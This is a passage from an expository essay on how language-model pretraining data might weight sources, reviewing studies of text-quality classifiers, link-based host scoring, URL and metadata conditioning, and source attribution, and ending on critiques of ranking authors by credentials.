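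Every model in the table learned from web pages, so the table compares styles of writing. Another experiment bears more directly on source weighting. Li and colleagues replaced a third of each of four versions of the crawl with text from Wikipedia, books, scientific preprints, the question site Stack Exchange and the code site GitHub. For models of 1.4 billion parameters, this raised the average for C4, an older and lightly filtered corpus, from 23.7 to 25.9, and it also helped two other weakly filtered corpora. But it lowered the average for DCLM's own filtered text from 31.1 to 29.9.

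This is probably the best result against giving reviewed sources more weight. The usual prestigious sources made up for poor filtering, but once the filtering was good, they displaced better web pages. However, the added third is a poor stand-in for reviewed text, because nobody referees most of what is on GitHub or Stack Exchange, and preprints appear before peer review. A third is also a very large share, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from adding only a few per cent.

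### FineWeb-Edu's ratings

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, rate 460,000 web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They then trained a much smaller model on 410,000 of these ratings to predict the score from an embedding of the page, and ran it over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. Pages that scored 3 or more became FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original.

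Under its instructions, Llama awards points one at a time. A page earns the first for giving some basic information on an educational topic, and later ones for being coherent, suiting a school curriculum, having a clear style and keeping to the subject. No point depends on whether the content is true, who wrote it or whether it cites anything, so a clear lesson that gives the wrong year for a treaty could score 5. Penedo and colleagues aimed the ratings at school level because they did not want Llama to favour highly technical pages such as the abstracts of scientific papers.

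In a test of 1.71-billion-parameter models trained on 350 billion tokens, switching from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the ARC score from 46% to 57%. The filter also increased the share of pages on education and history and reduced the share on business, entertainment and travel. Although the ratings ignored sources, the FineWeb-Edu model was better than the FineWeb model at predicting academic papers and worse at predicting Reddit posts. Selecting for an explanatory style therefore has some of the same effects as weighting by source.

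On 50,000 pages held back for checking, the smaller model agreed well with Llama about which pages deserved a 3 (an F1 score of 82%, where 100% would be perfect agreement). This score doesn't measure whether a teacher would have chosen the same pages.

### The mixture in SmolLM2

DCLM and FineWeb-Edu both select by text alone, but they select different pages. Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025), in *SmolLM2*, compared them while preparing a small open model at the company Hugging Face. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each corpus and from two blends:

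| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM | 40% FineWeb-Edu, 60% DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic exam) | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 | 36.5 |
| ARC (school science) | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 41.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 | 39.0 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a passage) | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 61.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 | 39.9 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

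FineWeb-Edu did better on school subjects, which fits a corpus of lessons, and DCLM did better on everyday common sense, which fits a corpus chosen for its likeness to conversational explanations. Both average about 51.5 over the six benchmarks. The 60/40 blend averages 52.0, but the 40/60 blend averages about 51, below either corpus alone. There is no obvious reason for that blend to do worse than both corpora, so differences of half a point here may be noise.

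Ben Allal and colleagues used the 60/40 blend of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM for the web text in the first 8 trillion tokens of SmolLM2's training. They reversed it to 40/60 for the last 3 trillion, because further trials suggested that more DCLM slightly improved MMLU scores at that point. In the final stage, the mixture was 58% web text, 24% code, 14% mathematics, and 4% synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories. Encyclopaedias and journals had no separate share. For two smaller models, the team ran FineWeb-Edu's classifier over DCLM, removed the pages that scored 0 and kept fewer of those that scored 1 or 2.

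The ranking of the two corpora depends partly on how a benchmark is scored. In Li and colleagues' comparison, with models of about 7 billion parameters, DCLM beat FineWeb-Edu on MMLU by 50.8 to 37.3, the reverse of the order in the table. Their software uses only the probability the model gives to each answer's letter, A to D. Under other software, which uses the probability of the full answer, the two corpora performed about equally well. A developer who compares text classifiers by benchmark is therefore relying on someone else's choice of scoring method.

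### What a classifier removes

Tests by Nait Saada and colleagues at Apple and Oxford largely contradicted the usual explanation for why quality classifiers work. That explanation is that there isn't enough excellent text to train on, so the classifier finds web pages that resemble it.

The researchers trained models of 350 million parameters on text from RedPajama-V2, a large web corpus, varying the positive set and the fraction of the crawl they kept. The positive sets included OpenOrca (instructions with answers), KnowledgePile (web text rich in knowledge), a collection of mathematical web pages, the OpenHermes and ELI5 pair from DCLM, and the questions from ARC-Easy, a school science test. They measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy and its loss on the positive set. If filtering works by imitation, a stricter filter should reduce that loss.

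Accuracy mostly rose as the filter became stricter, although it dropped at the strictest setting for the mathematical pages. The loss, however, fell at first and then rose for every positive set except ARC-Easy. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the supposedly ideal text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

Under the formula for the ideal score, a positive document that resembles ordinary web text gets a low score, so the classifier in effect filters the positive set too. The researchers confirmed this by sorting KnowledgePile into ten groups by score. As they tightened the filter, loss kept falling on the top group but rose sharply on the bottom group. The top group was also the most similar to the benchmark questions.

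They then compared the classifier with importance sampling, which imitates the positive set by choosing web text whose overall make-up matches it. With OpenOrca as the target, importance sampling gave a lower loss on OpenOrca but worse benchmark results than the classifier. Importance sampling did better on the benchmark only when the benchmark itself was the target.

Their most quoted result shows that a second, stricter round of filtering helps. They wanted a high-quality set large enough to train on, so they took the top 20% of the web crawl according to a classifier based on OpenOrca. A model trained on that set reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used the set as positive examples for a second classifier, kept only the top 1% of what it selected, and reached 53.8%. Because the "high-quality set" was itself filtered web text, the result doesn't show that web pages can replace journals or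 encyclopaedias.

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering works more by removing bad text than by finding good text, and they advise developers not to select a tiny "golden" subset. This advice seems slightly at odds with the success of their own 1% selection, but a further experiment supports it better. If one set of documents is cleaner than another, they argue, a model trained on the clean set should predict even the dirty set better than a model trained on the dirty set does. This mostly held when they made text dirty by shuffling the tokens of some documents, but not when they sorted documents by classifier score. With OpenOrca as the positive set, groups with middling scores were better to train on, by this test, than either the bottom 30% or the top 5%. The top of the ranking apparently contains text of a particular kind rather than text that is better for every purpose.

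The same classifier also gave short pages higher scores, regardless of their quality, because OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages. Restricting the lengths of the OpenOrca examples did not remove this bias. It disappeared only when the researchers chose shorter negative examples to match. KnowledgePile's classifier had no such bias. No positive set was best on every benchmark.

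The researchers caught the difference in length because length is easy to measure. Other accidental differences between the two sets, such as dialect or heavy use of bullet points, would be harder to notice, and they can affect whose writing gets through. Judging "the text alone" always means comparing it with a collection of examples that a person chose.

### Links as a measure of reputation

A site can have a reputation without having editors. Search engines have long treated a link from one site to another as a small public vote. PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. If this kind of reputation improved training, developers could easily compute a source weight for almost the entire web.

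Li and colleagues tested using PageRank to select well-linked pages for DCLM. A model trained on the top 20% of pages averaged 26.1, below the 27.5 for a model trained without the filter and the 30.2 for one trained on pages selected by their fastText classifier.

Two years later, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, looked at links more closely with a method called WebGraphMix. They used Common Crawl's map of 439.6 million links between 13.9 million hosts, where a host is a site such as en.wikipedia.org. Each document gets its host's score, so the weighting depends only on the source, not on the text.

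One of their two main measures is betweenness centrality. For a host v, it is

c(v) = Σ σ(s, t | v) ÷ σ(s, t)

where the sum runs over all pairs of other hosts s and t, σ(s, t) is the number of shortest chains of links from s to t, and σ(s, t | v) is the number of those chains that pass through v. If A links to B and B links to C, and there is no other route, then B lies on the only path from A to C and gets a score of 1 for that pair. A host scores highly if it connects parts of the web that would otherwise be far apart.

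The other measure, Katz centrality, counts connections to well-connected hosts:

c(v) = τ + η Σ c(u)

The sum runs over the neighbours u of host v, τ is every host's starting score, and η is a small fraction. With τ = 1 and η = 0.1, a host whose ten neighbours each have a score of 1 gets 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. If the neighbours each have a score of 2, the host gets 3.

Badoni and colleagues trained models of 412 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens and models of 1.4 billion parameters on about 28 billion. They selected documents from the most central hosts, the most peripheral hosts, or a blend of the two. The larger models had these average accuracies on 23 tests, without the rescaling that Li and colleagues apply:

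| Selection | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 39.8 |
| Top hosts by a PageRank-like score | 39.6 |
| Central hosts only (betweenness / Katz) | 39.4 / 39.2 |
| Peripheral hosts only (betweenness / Katz) | 40.0 / 40.5 |
| Half central, half peripheral (betweenness) | 41.4 |
| DCLM's text classifier only | 42.3 |
| Half central, half peripheral, with the text classifier | 43.8 |

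The PageRank-like score is eigenvector centrality, which is closely related to PageRank but takes less computation. Favoring hosts that scored high on it gave no gain, as Li and colleagues had found for PageRank, and favoring central hosts by either of the other measures gave none either. Text from hosts that hardly anyone links to was slightly more useful than text from the best-connected hosts, as people who distrust source rankings would expect.

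The gain from the half-and-half blend is harder to interpret. Badoni and colleagues suggest that models benefit from both kinds of host because they learn widely reusable patterns from central hosts and specialised knowledge from peripheral ones. But more than half of the rise from 39.8 to 41.4 comes from three tests: CommonsenseQA, a bracket-matching exercise, and logic puzzles from the American law school entrance exam. At 412 million parameters, the same blend scored 31.5, a point below uniform sampling, and the best of six blends gained only 0.1. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the benefit grows with model size, but with results from only two sizes, it could also be chance.

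A similar doubt applies to the 43.8%. To combine the two signals, the researchers replace each score s with e^(s − max), where max is the highest score of that type. They then multiply the link and text scores for the central half and divide one by the other for the peripheral half. Facebook has the highest betweenness, 0.198, while most hosts have less than 0.00001. The link factor is therefore about e^−0.198 = 0.82 for nearly every host, so the ranking should depend almost entirely on the text. All 18 combinations they tried still beat the text classifier alone, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. But nearly two-thirds of the largest gain comes from two tests, CommonsenseQA and the yes-or-no reading test BoolQ, on which the classifier alone had done worse than uniform sampling.

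The results on central hosts are limited evidence against weighting by editorial review, because the study did not separate reviewed hosts from unreviewed ones. The four hosts with the highest betweenness are Facebook, Google, YouTube and Instagram. The next six include LinkedIn and sites full of marketing articles, with Wikipedia in tenth place. Site owners link to Facebook because they have a page there, and no editor checks what people post on it. The peripheral hosts include a Swedish drama company, a poetry blog and the raffle rules of a Canadian social club. The experiment therefore counts against popularity as a measure of worth, but a journal that specialists trust and few others link to could easily fall among the peripheral hosts.

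### Benchmarks and truth

If the 45 pages in the treaty example are equally well written, a text classifier gives them similar scores and keeps or drops them together, so the false pages still outnumber the true ones by eight to one. A classifier could help indirectly if careless writers tend to get facts wrong, but none of these experiments measured whether the text that passed the filter was more accurate than the text that failed.

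The benchmarks would hardly have revealed it either way. Many tasks in DCLM's suite involve finishing a story, matching brackets, identifying what a pronoun refers to or finding an answer in a given passage. A false date learned in training has little effect on any of these. MMLU does test knowledge, but every model in the WebGraphMix study scored within about two points of the 25% that guessing would give, so its scores couldn't be used to distinguish good training data from bad.

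In the WebGraphMix study, the text classifier raised the score on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* from 15.3% to 26.8%, while the half-and-half blend of hosts lowered it to 13.0%. This supports judging the text, since a model that answers more quiz questions has learned more facts. But it doesn't show what the model does when its sources disagree, because quiz questions are seldom about things that most web pages get wrong. Li and colleagues' full suite of 53 tests includes a 219-question test of whether models can tell popular misconceptions from the truth, but its result counts for only one fifty-third of an average.

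## The case for labelling sources and letting the model learn from the labels

A third group would keep varied text and label each document with its source, rather than repeat reviewed text or throw out the rest. The model would then learn during training what each source is good for. It could learn, for example, to rely on an encyclopaedia for treaty dates and a repair forum for fixing a jammed printer, so the developer wouldn't have to decide which source deserves more weight.

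A formula in *Steerable by Design* (2026) shows why a label could matter. It describes a corpus that mixes Wikipedia with Reddit. Without labels, a model has to guess from the wording which of the two it is reading, and its forecast is a blend:

p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) = Σ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, f) × p(f | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the sources f, and its last factor is the probability the model assigns to each source. A few sentences in the style of Reddit raise the probability of Reddit, which changes the prediction for xₜ. If a label names the source, the sum reduces to p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, f).

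In the treaty example, suppose all 40 pages with the wrong year are forum posts and all 5 with the right year are encyclopaedia articles. If a prompt has no label and its wording fits both sources equally well, the model gives the forum a probability of 40 ÷ 45 of being the source. The wrong year then gets a probability of (40 ÷ 45) × 1 + (5 ÷ 45) × 0 = 0.89, as it did under ordinary training. With an encyclopaedia label in front, the wrong year gets 0, and training doesn't have to count each reviewed page eight times.

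Labelling works only if the accurate and inaccurate pages come from sources with different labels. Someone also has to put the label before the question. An operator who puts "encyclopaedia" before every question is still ranking the sources, but after training, when changing the ranking takes almost no effort.

### Control codes and site names

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg's books, Amazon reviews, news archives, 45 Reddit forums and other collections. Every stretch of text began with a code for its collection, and many web pages also began with their address. The codes changed what the finished model wrote. After the words "A knife", it produced a horror story under the code Horror and a four-star product review under Reviews. Users could also invent a web address containing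 a subject or a date, and the model would write text to match.

The same model can work backwards, from a text to its likely source. By Bayes' rule,

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) × p(c)

where c is a code and x is the text. The code that makes the text most probable, after allowing for how common each code is, marks the part of the training data that the text most resembles.

Text can resemble a reliable source and still be wrong. One of the published samples is a fluent encyclopaedia entry on anarchism, generated with the Wikipedia code. According to the entry, Pierre-Joseph Proudhon coined the word in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1844). Karl Marx wrote that book as an attack on Proudhon and published it in 1847.

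The best early evidence that labels affect knowledge as well as style comes from invented data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people and calculated how many bits of fact each model had stored, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 when each appeared 100 times.

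The researchers then diluted the biographies with "junk" that made up seven-eighths of the tokens. The junk was also biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models' capacity for useful facts could fall to a twentieth of what it had been. At 300 appearances, it still fell to a third. But when the researchers put one special token in front of every useful biography, the models kept half of their capacity at 100 appearances and all of it at 300.

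Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to writing "wikipedia.org" at the top of every Wikipedia paragraph. They conclude that a model can learn which sites are rich in knowledge, and learn more from them, without anyone identifying those sites for it.

In this experiment, however, the junk was no less true than the useful text, since all the people were fictional and all the biographies came from the same templates. The useful facts differed only in being repeated often enough to learn. When the researchers made the junk repetitive by drawing it from only 1,000 people, it did no harm even without a token. So the token helped the models separate text worth memorising from text that wasn't. By that standard, a site that repeats one false story in a thousand versions would be well worth memorising.

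### MeCo: web addresses in pretraining

Gao and colleagues brought the idea to real web text with a method they call MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown".

For the first 90% of training, each document follows the address of its site, but not of the particular page. The loss excludes the address. In preliminary trials, also training the model to predict the address slightly worsened the results.

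The last 10% of training uses plain documents without addresses. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, follows its planned schedule, and nothing else changes. This "cooldown" gets the model used to unlabelled text, such as most users' questions. Without it, a model that saw addresses throughout training averaged only 50.3 on ten tests when the addresses were left out, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. The cooldown raised the average to 56.7, slightly above the 56.4 from scattering the same share of unlabelled documents through the whole run.

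Those figures come from 1.6-billion-parameter models trained on 160 billion tokens of DCLM, the web corpus that Li and colleagues filtered by text alone. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo matched it with 33% less data. MeCo also did slightly better than a further round of text filtering, which gave 56.0. Labels can therefore improve training even on a corpus that a text classifier has already filtered.

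The effect varied a lot between tests. More than half of the net gain in the average came from one test, OpenBookQA, where the score rose from 46.0 to 51.2. MMLU barely changed (36.1 to 36.3), and three tests of common sense fell by about a point or more. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the score rose from 35.2 to 38.5, but ordinary training on 240 billion tokens reached 37.8. The model was also no better at predicting unseen text. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but they saw gains at four model sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and on two other web corpora, which is some evidence that the effect is real.

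### Choosing an address when asking a question

A model trained this way also responds to addresses after training, even though its last documents had none. Gao and colleagues put different addresses in front of test questions and gave the model no worked examples:

| Address before the question | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 48.4 | 43.2 |
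| boards.4chan.org, an anonymous forum | 53.6 | 47.8 | 41.1 |
| www.factmonster.com, a trivia site | 60.9 | 52.4 | 45.7 |

The trivia site's address may have cued the model to produce a certain kind of text, without the model trusting the site more. Trivia sites are full of questions with short answers, which is what these tests look like. Made-up addresses worked too. The researchers wrote one to suit each of the ten tests, such as www.factquizmaster.com, and the average rose from 56.7 to 57.2. An ordinary model gained only 0.1 from the same addresses. A made-up site has no record of accuracy, so the model must have been responding to the words in its name.

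A plain-text address is also easy to forge, since any user can type "en.wikipedia.org" above a false claim. Text in an encyclopaedia's style can have a similar effect without any label. *Steerable by Design* deals with this by moving the signal out of the text. It describes the coming passage with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate, often recognisable patterns. These features go through a separate encoder, whose output the model can use while it processes the text but nothing in the text can alter. The features describe what a passage is like rather than who published it, but a developer could presumably supply a source label in the same way.

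### Grouping or reputation

The most informative test of MeCo replaced each site's name with a random string, so every page from one site might begin with "7dsjuj3a-olp0". These strings did not indicate whether a page came from Wikipedia, a university or a government. The model's average score was 56.7, the same as with real addresses.

This result suggests that labels help by showing which documents belong together, even if they don't reveal the publisher's name or standing. Labels that grouped pages by subject worked almost as well. Gao and colleagues had another language model write a short topic for each page, such as "technology leader biography", and got 56.6. Cruder groups, such as one for all sites ending in ".org", did worse.

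The gain from labelling doesn't depend on the source names themselves, since random strings also produced it. The model could still be doing what supporters of labelling hope for, which is discovering that pages under one string are full of dates and names, and learning more from them. Gao and colleagues mention this as one possible explanation. The other is that labels help the model organise what it learns without any notion of which groups are better. Their experiments can't distinguish the two. The names matter only later, for steering the model, because nobody could use "fact quiz" to steer a model that had learned from random strings.

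Other researchers have had mixed results. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, with a label on 90% of the text. They compared three kinds of label: web addresses, FineWeb-Edu's quality scores, and a classification by topic and format. With web addresses, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. The other two made no clear difference, and adding either of them to the address removed the address's benefit.

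The gain also depended on whether the prompt included worked examples. Addresses raised the average over nine tests from 46.7 to 47.8 when five examples came before each question, but only from 46.7 to 46.9 with no examples. Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo, which saves plain text for the end of training, and found no improvement with or without examples. They used a different corpus and different scoring software, which may explain the failure, but the result shows that developers can't count on the 33% saving in every setup.

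Some of the same researchers soon revised the claim that only addresses work. FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that score 3 or more, so a rounded quality score divides its pages into just three groups. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) gave the score to a tenth of a point instead, and replaced the fixed list of topics with open-ended descriptions by a language model. Both changes helped:

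| Label before the text | Average over nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Site name only | 47.2 |
| Only the part after the site name | 46.9 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, to a tenth of a point | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, open-ended | 47.3 |
| Five new tokens, the same for every document | 47.1 |

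The differences are small, but the pattern weakens the case for provenance in particular. The site's name accounts for only about half of the full address's gain, and the rest of the address often summarises the page, as in "/wiki/Metadata". A finely graded quality score, computed from the text alone, did as well as the site's name, and five tokens that carried no information did nearly as well. The researchers found that the model's attention to these tokens varied with the document's quality, so it had apparently learned a rough measure of quality without being given one.

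The benefits of different labels didn't add together. A model given both the address and the fine-grained quality score learned faster at first but ended about level with a model trained the ordinary way. Fan and colleagues say they still don't clearly understand why labels help.

At least one developer has used labels at full scale without waiting for an explanation. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model that uses 11 billion parameters per token. Every training document began with a readable line giving its type (such as book, paper, code or web page), language, domain and source. At first the model had to predict this line as well as the text. Later in training, the developers removed the line from the loss, assuming the model had learned to use it by then. Their stated reasons are faster and more data-efficient training, not accuracy.

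### Harm when prompts are short

The treaty question, "In what year did the two countries sign?", is so short that it gives a model little evidence about what kind of source would answer it. A study of artificial languages suggests that labels could do harm in this situation.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, built sentences in five steps. Each step had two alternative sets of grammar rules, so there were 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. A label could reveal the choice made at none, one, three or all five of the steps. In training, half of the sentences carried the label and half had blanks in its place. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a sentence, without a label, and checked whether it could finish the sentence grammatically:

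| Steps revealed by the label in training | 5 tokens given | 10 tokens given | 25 tokens given | 50 tokens given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

The models trained with detailed labels almost always failed when given only five tokens. When given ten or more, those trained with three-step labels did better than the model trained without labels.

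The blend formula helps explain this. To answer an unlabelled question, the model must estimate p(f | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), the probability of each source given the text so far. It practises this constantly in ordinary training but can skip it when the text is labelled. Higuchi and colleagues tested this by trying to identify the grammar from the models' internal activity. After five tokens, they did no better than chance for models trained with three or five steps revealed. By 50 or 100 tokens, the gap had mostly closed. Average loss on unlabelled text was about the same for all the models, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the problem.

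Experiments on real web text have not found damage on this scale. In the experiment with web addresses and no worked examples, Fan and colleagues found that the addresses neither helped nor hurt. Ordinary language may reveal its source sooner than an artificial grammar does, and a deployed chatbot often receives long instructions before the user's question. Still, both studies found that labels help more when the prompt is long, and a factual question on its own is a very short prompt.

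### Labels and rival facts

In most of these tests, the model doesn't have to choose between two answers it saw in training. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) come closer in *MAPLE*. Their example is "When does the school year start?", where September is right for the United States but wrong for Australia. They trained models from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, with or without the web address, country and continent in front of each article. They asked each of 1,700 such questions once for each of two countries, and counted how often the model preferred the right answer both times.

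Models trained with and without labels were both given the country in the prompt, so the comparison measures the effect of training with labels. Labels raised the success rate from 6.0% to 7.8% at 1 billion parameters and from 21.4% to 24.1% at 3 billion. The gain is consistent but modest, and tripling the model's size raised the rate far more. Most of the benefit in predicting news text came from the web address, which often reveals the country anyway. Labels could not make up for missing articles. When the researchers left out a continent, the models predicted its news less well, with or without labels.

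*MAPLE* supports one part of the argument, that a model can hold two conflicting claims and tie each to its source. But both answers in *MAPLE* are correct somewhere, whereas in the treaty example one year is wrong and the label doesn't indicate which. The model could learn perfectly that forums give one year and encyclopaedias another, and still have no reason to prefer the encyclopaedia when a question comes without a label.

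### Implicit meta-learning: working out which source to trust

Labelling would solve that problem only if training taught the model to take some sources more seriously than others. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen, at least in a small artificial setting.

They started with a finished model, Pythia, with 2.8 billion parameters, and a set of facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with meaningless aliases. Some training documents were definitions that tied an alias to a person, such as

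qwerty xyz Cleopatra

Here "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag, one of two random strings that each stand for a source. Other documents were questions and answers that used only the alias, such as "What did xyz do? Queen".

In stage one, the model trained on definitions together with questions and answers. Definitions under the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, while those under the unreliable tag never did. For example, an unreliable definition might define "abc" as Socrates when, according to the answers, abc had lived in the United Kingdom. The model could therefore predict the answers better by using the reliable definitions, and would do worse if it used the unreliable ones.

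In stage two, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, again under both tags but with no questions or answers. Nothing in this stage showed which definitions to use. Yet when the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model's answers followed the definitions under the reliable tag more often. Its training loss was practically the same for both kinds, so it had learned both equally well as text. The difference in its answers came purely from how the two tags had been used in stage one.

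The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because the model learned something about how to learn, though nobody designed the training to teach it that. The effect was small but held up over 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, perhaps because the method requires a model to know, for example, that Socrates didn't live in the United Kingdom. It also appeared in LLaMA 2, in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in a network that reads images of digits.

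One possible mechanism involves gradients. After stage one, a new definition and its matching questions pushed the parameters in more similar directions when the definition had the reliable tag than when it had the other tag. Learning a definition with the reliable tag would then also improve the answers to its questions. The researchers found some support for this explanation but don't regard it as complete.

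In one variation of the experiment, 95% of definitions with the reliable tag were true and 95% of those with the unreliable tag were false. The model followed the reliable tag's false definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones, even though the answers in its own training data contradicted the false definitions. This is a concern for anyone who hopes to rely on the effect, because a model might repeat an error from a respected journal even when a blog post in its training data is correct.

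The other result involves a third tag that was absent from stage one. When the researchers asked directly who an alias referred to, the model did better on definitions under this new tag than on those under the reliable one. If it had learned to give extra weight to the reliable tag, it should have done better under that tag. It may mainly have learned to discount the unreliable tag, but that alone wouldn't make it do better under a new tag than under one that had always been reliable. The researchers say they are unsure how to explain the result. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better under the reliable tag than under the new one.

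These experiments are weak evidence about pretraining. The training data had only two main sources, each attached to about a thousand definitions in stage one, and the questions tested all of those definitions. A web crawl has millions of sites. Most contribute a few pages that mix good and bad claims, and a given claim may appear only once in the corpus. The one experiment that trained a language model from scratch used a toy problem and found only a weak effect. Tests of which sources trained models favor are more direct, but they can't show that labels produced the preference.

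A deeper problem is that these experiments defined a source as reliable if its statements helped to predict other training text, which matches accuracy only if the other text is accurate. In the treaty example, the 40 forum pages agree with one another, so a model that rated sources by agreement would count the 5 encyclopaedia articles as unreliable. Under this rule, the model would favour reviewed sources on the few points where they differ from the rest of the corpus only if they agreed with it on most others. This seems plausible for encyclopaedias, but none of these studies tested it.

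### Teaching a model to name its source

Labels could also help a model cite the document an answer came from, so that readers could look at the document and decide whether to believe it. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to teach this to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters.

One experiment used 100,000 short documents, each with facts about two to four fictional people. Each document had an identifier made from the first letters of those people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". No fact appeared in more than one document, so every question had exactly one correct source. The model first trained on all the documents with their identifiers, then practised answering questions and citing the identifier for only half of the documents. The experiment then tested whether it could cite the other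 half.

The position of the identifier mattered a lot. Putting it once at the start or end of the document didn't work, probably because the model tied it to the whole document rather than to individual facts. Repeating it after every sentence did work, but it increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A more efficient method put the identifier once at the end and trained the model to write out the rest of the document before citing it. Both methods also needed several copies of each document, each with the sentences in a different order.

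With repeated identifiers, the model correctly answered 88.8% of the questions about the other half, compared with 80.9% for a model trained without identifiers. When its answer was right, its first choice of source was right 47.3% of the time. With random eight-digit identifiers, it answered more questions correctly (95.9%) but cited the right source less often (39.8%). Only one document contained each answer in these tests, whereas thousands of pages on the web may give the same fact.

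Putting identifiers at the start also produced the worst answers of all the arrangements. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the model had come to rely on an identifier and did badly without one, which is the problem that MeCo's plain-text cooldown addresses. *Beyond URLs* later placed web addresses after real web pages, so that the model had to predict the address from the text. This raised the average on general tests only from 46.7 to 46.8, and the researchers didn't test whether the model could cite a page when it answered a question.

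To limit the downsides, Khalifa and colleagues suggest giving identifiers only to sources that developers already know to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. A developer who did that would again be choosing sources by their reputation.

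## The case against ranking authors by their standing

Reserving identifiers for reliable sources requires someone to decide which sources are reliable. A fourth group of critics objects to judging reliability by an author's standing, such as a degree, a title or a post at a famous university.

Critics call the practice credentialism, a term originally used about hiring. Harris (2025), in *Credentialism at Work*, defines it partly as using credentials for their signalling power rather than for the skills and knowledge they convey. The equivalent in a training corpus would be giving a document more weight because a professor wrote it, regardless of its content. The objection combines three charges, each of which needs its own evidence.

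### Truth, silence and shared errors

One objection is that an author's standing is a poor proxy for truth. Harris points out that American employers ask for more credentials when unemployment is high and fewer when it is low, even though the job requires the same skills. Credentials also cover only one field. A Nobel prize in economics isn't evidence of expertise in vaccines, but a reputation score attached to the laureate's name would raise the weight of their articles on both subjects. Researchers can test this objection by measuring how closely standing tracks accuracy.

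Another charge is that ranking by standing silences people who have no access to institutions. In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) uses the title phrase for cases where a hearer, out of prejudice, gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves. In her example, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge correctly suspects Tom Ripley of murdering her fiancé, and the fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition. He misses the truth, and he also wrongs Marge by not treating her as someone who can know things. Fricker adds that an accent can similarly lower a speaker's credibility, because it hints at her class and education.

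Because hearers have to judge strangers quickly, Fricker accepts that a stereotype can be a proper guide if it isn't misleading. By this standard, a developer could fairly give a pharmacist's writing extra weight on drug doses, but it would be unfair to discount a patient's accurate account of side effects merely because no journal had published it. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) applies Fricker's idea to AI and lists credibility weighting among the ways a system can marginalise a community's knowledge.

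The last objection is that weighting by standing makes errors harder to correct when institutions share them. Suppose five encyclopaedia articles copied the wrong treaty year from one textbook, and a local historian who checked the archive posts the right year on a personal website. A model that counted pages equally would give the right year a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 5) = 0.17. If each encyclopaedia article had a weight of 8 and the website had a weight of 1, the probability would fall to 1 ÷ (1 + 40) = 0.02. Both calculations treat the five articles as independent sources, which overstates the evidence for the wrong year.

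Peer review may also delay corrections. According to *Emerging trends in peer review*, reviewers initially rejected many papers that later won their authors Nobel prizes, and some commentators see a systematic bias against replications. Replications test whether an accepted result holds, so a bias against them would let shared errors last longer. The Nobel cases are weaker evidence because they leave out the rejected papers that were wrong.

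### The school newspaper study

Much of the evidence in this debate concerns writing style. Sociolinguists, who study how language varies between social groups, use the term "language ideology" for shared, often unspoken beliefs about language that people use to justify how society treats it. One example is the belief that newspaper prose is more correct than a regional dialect.

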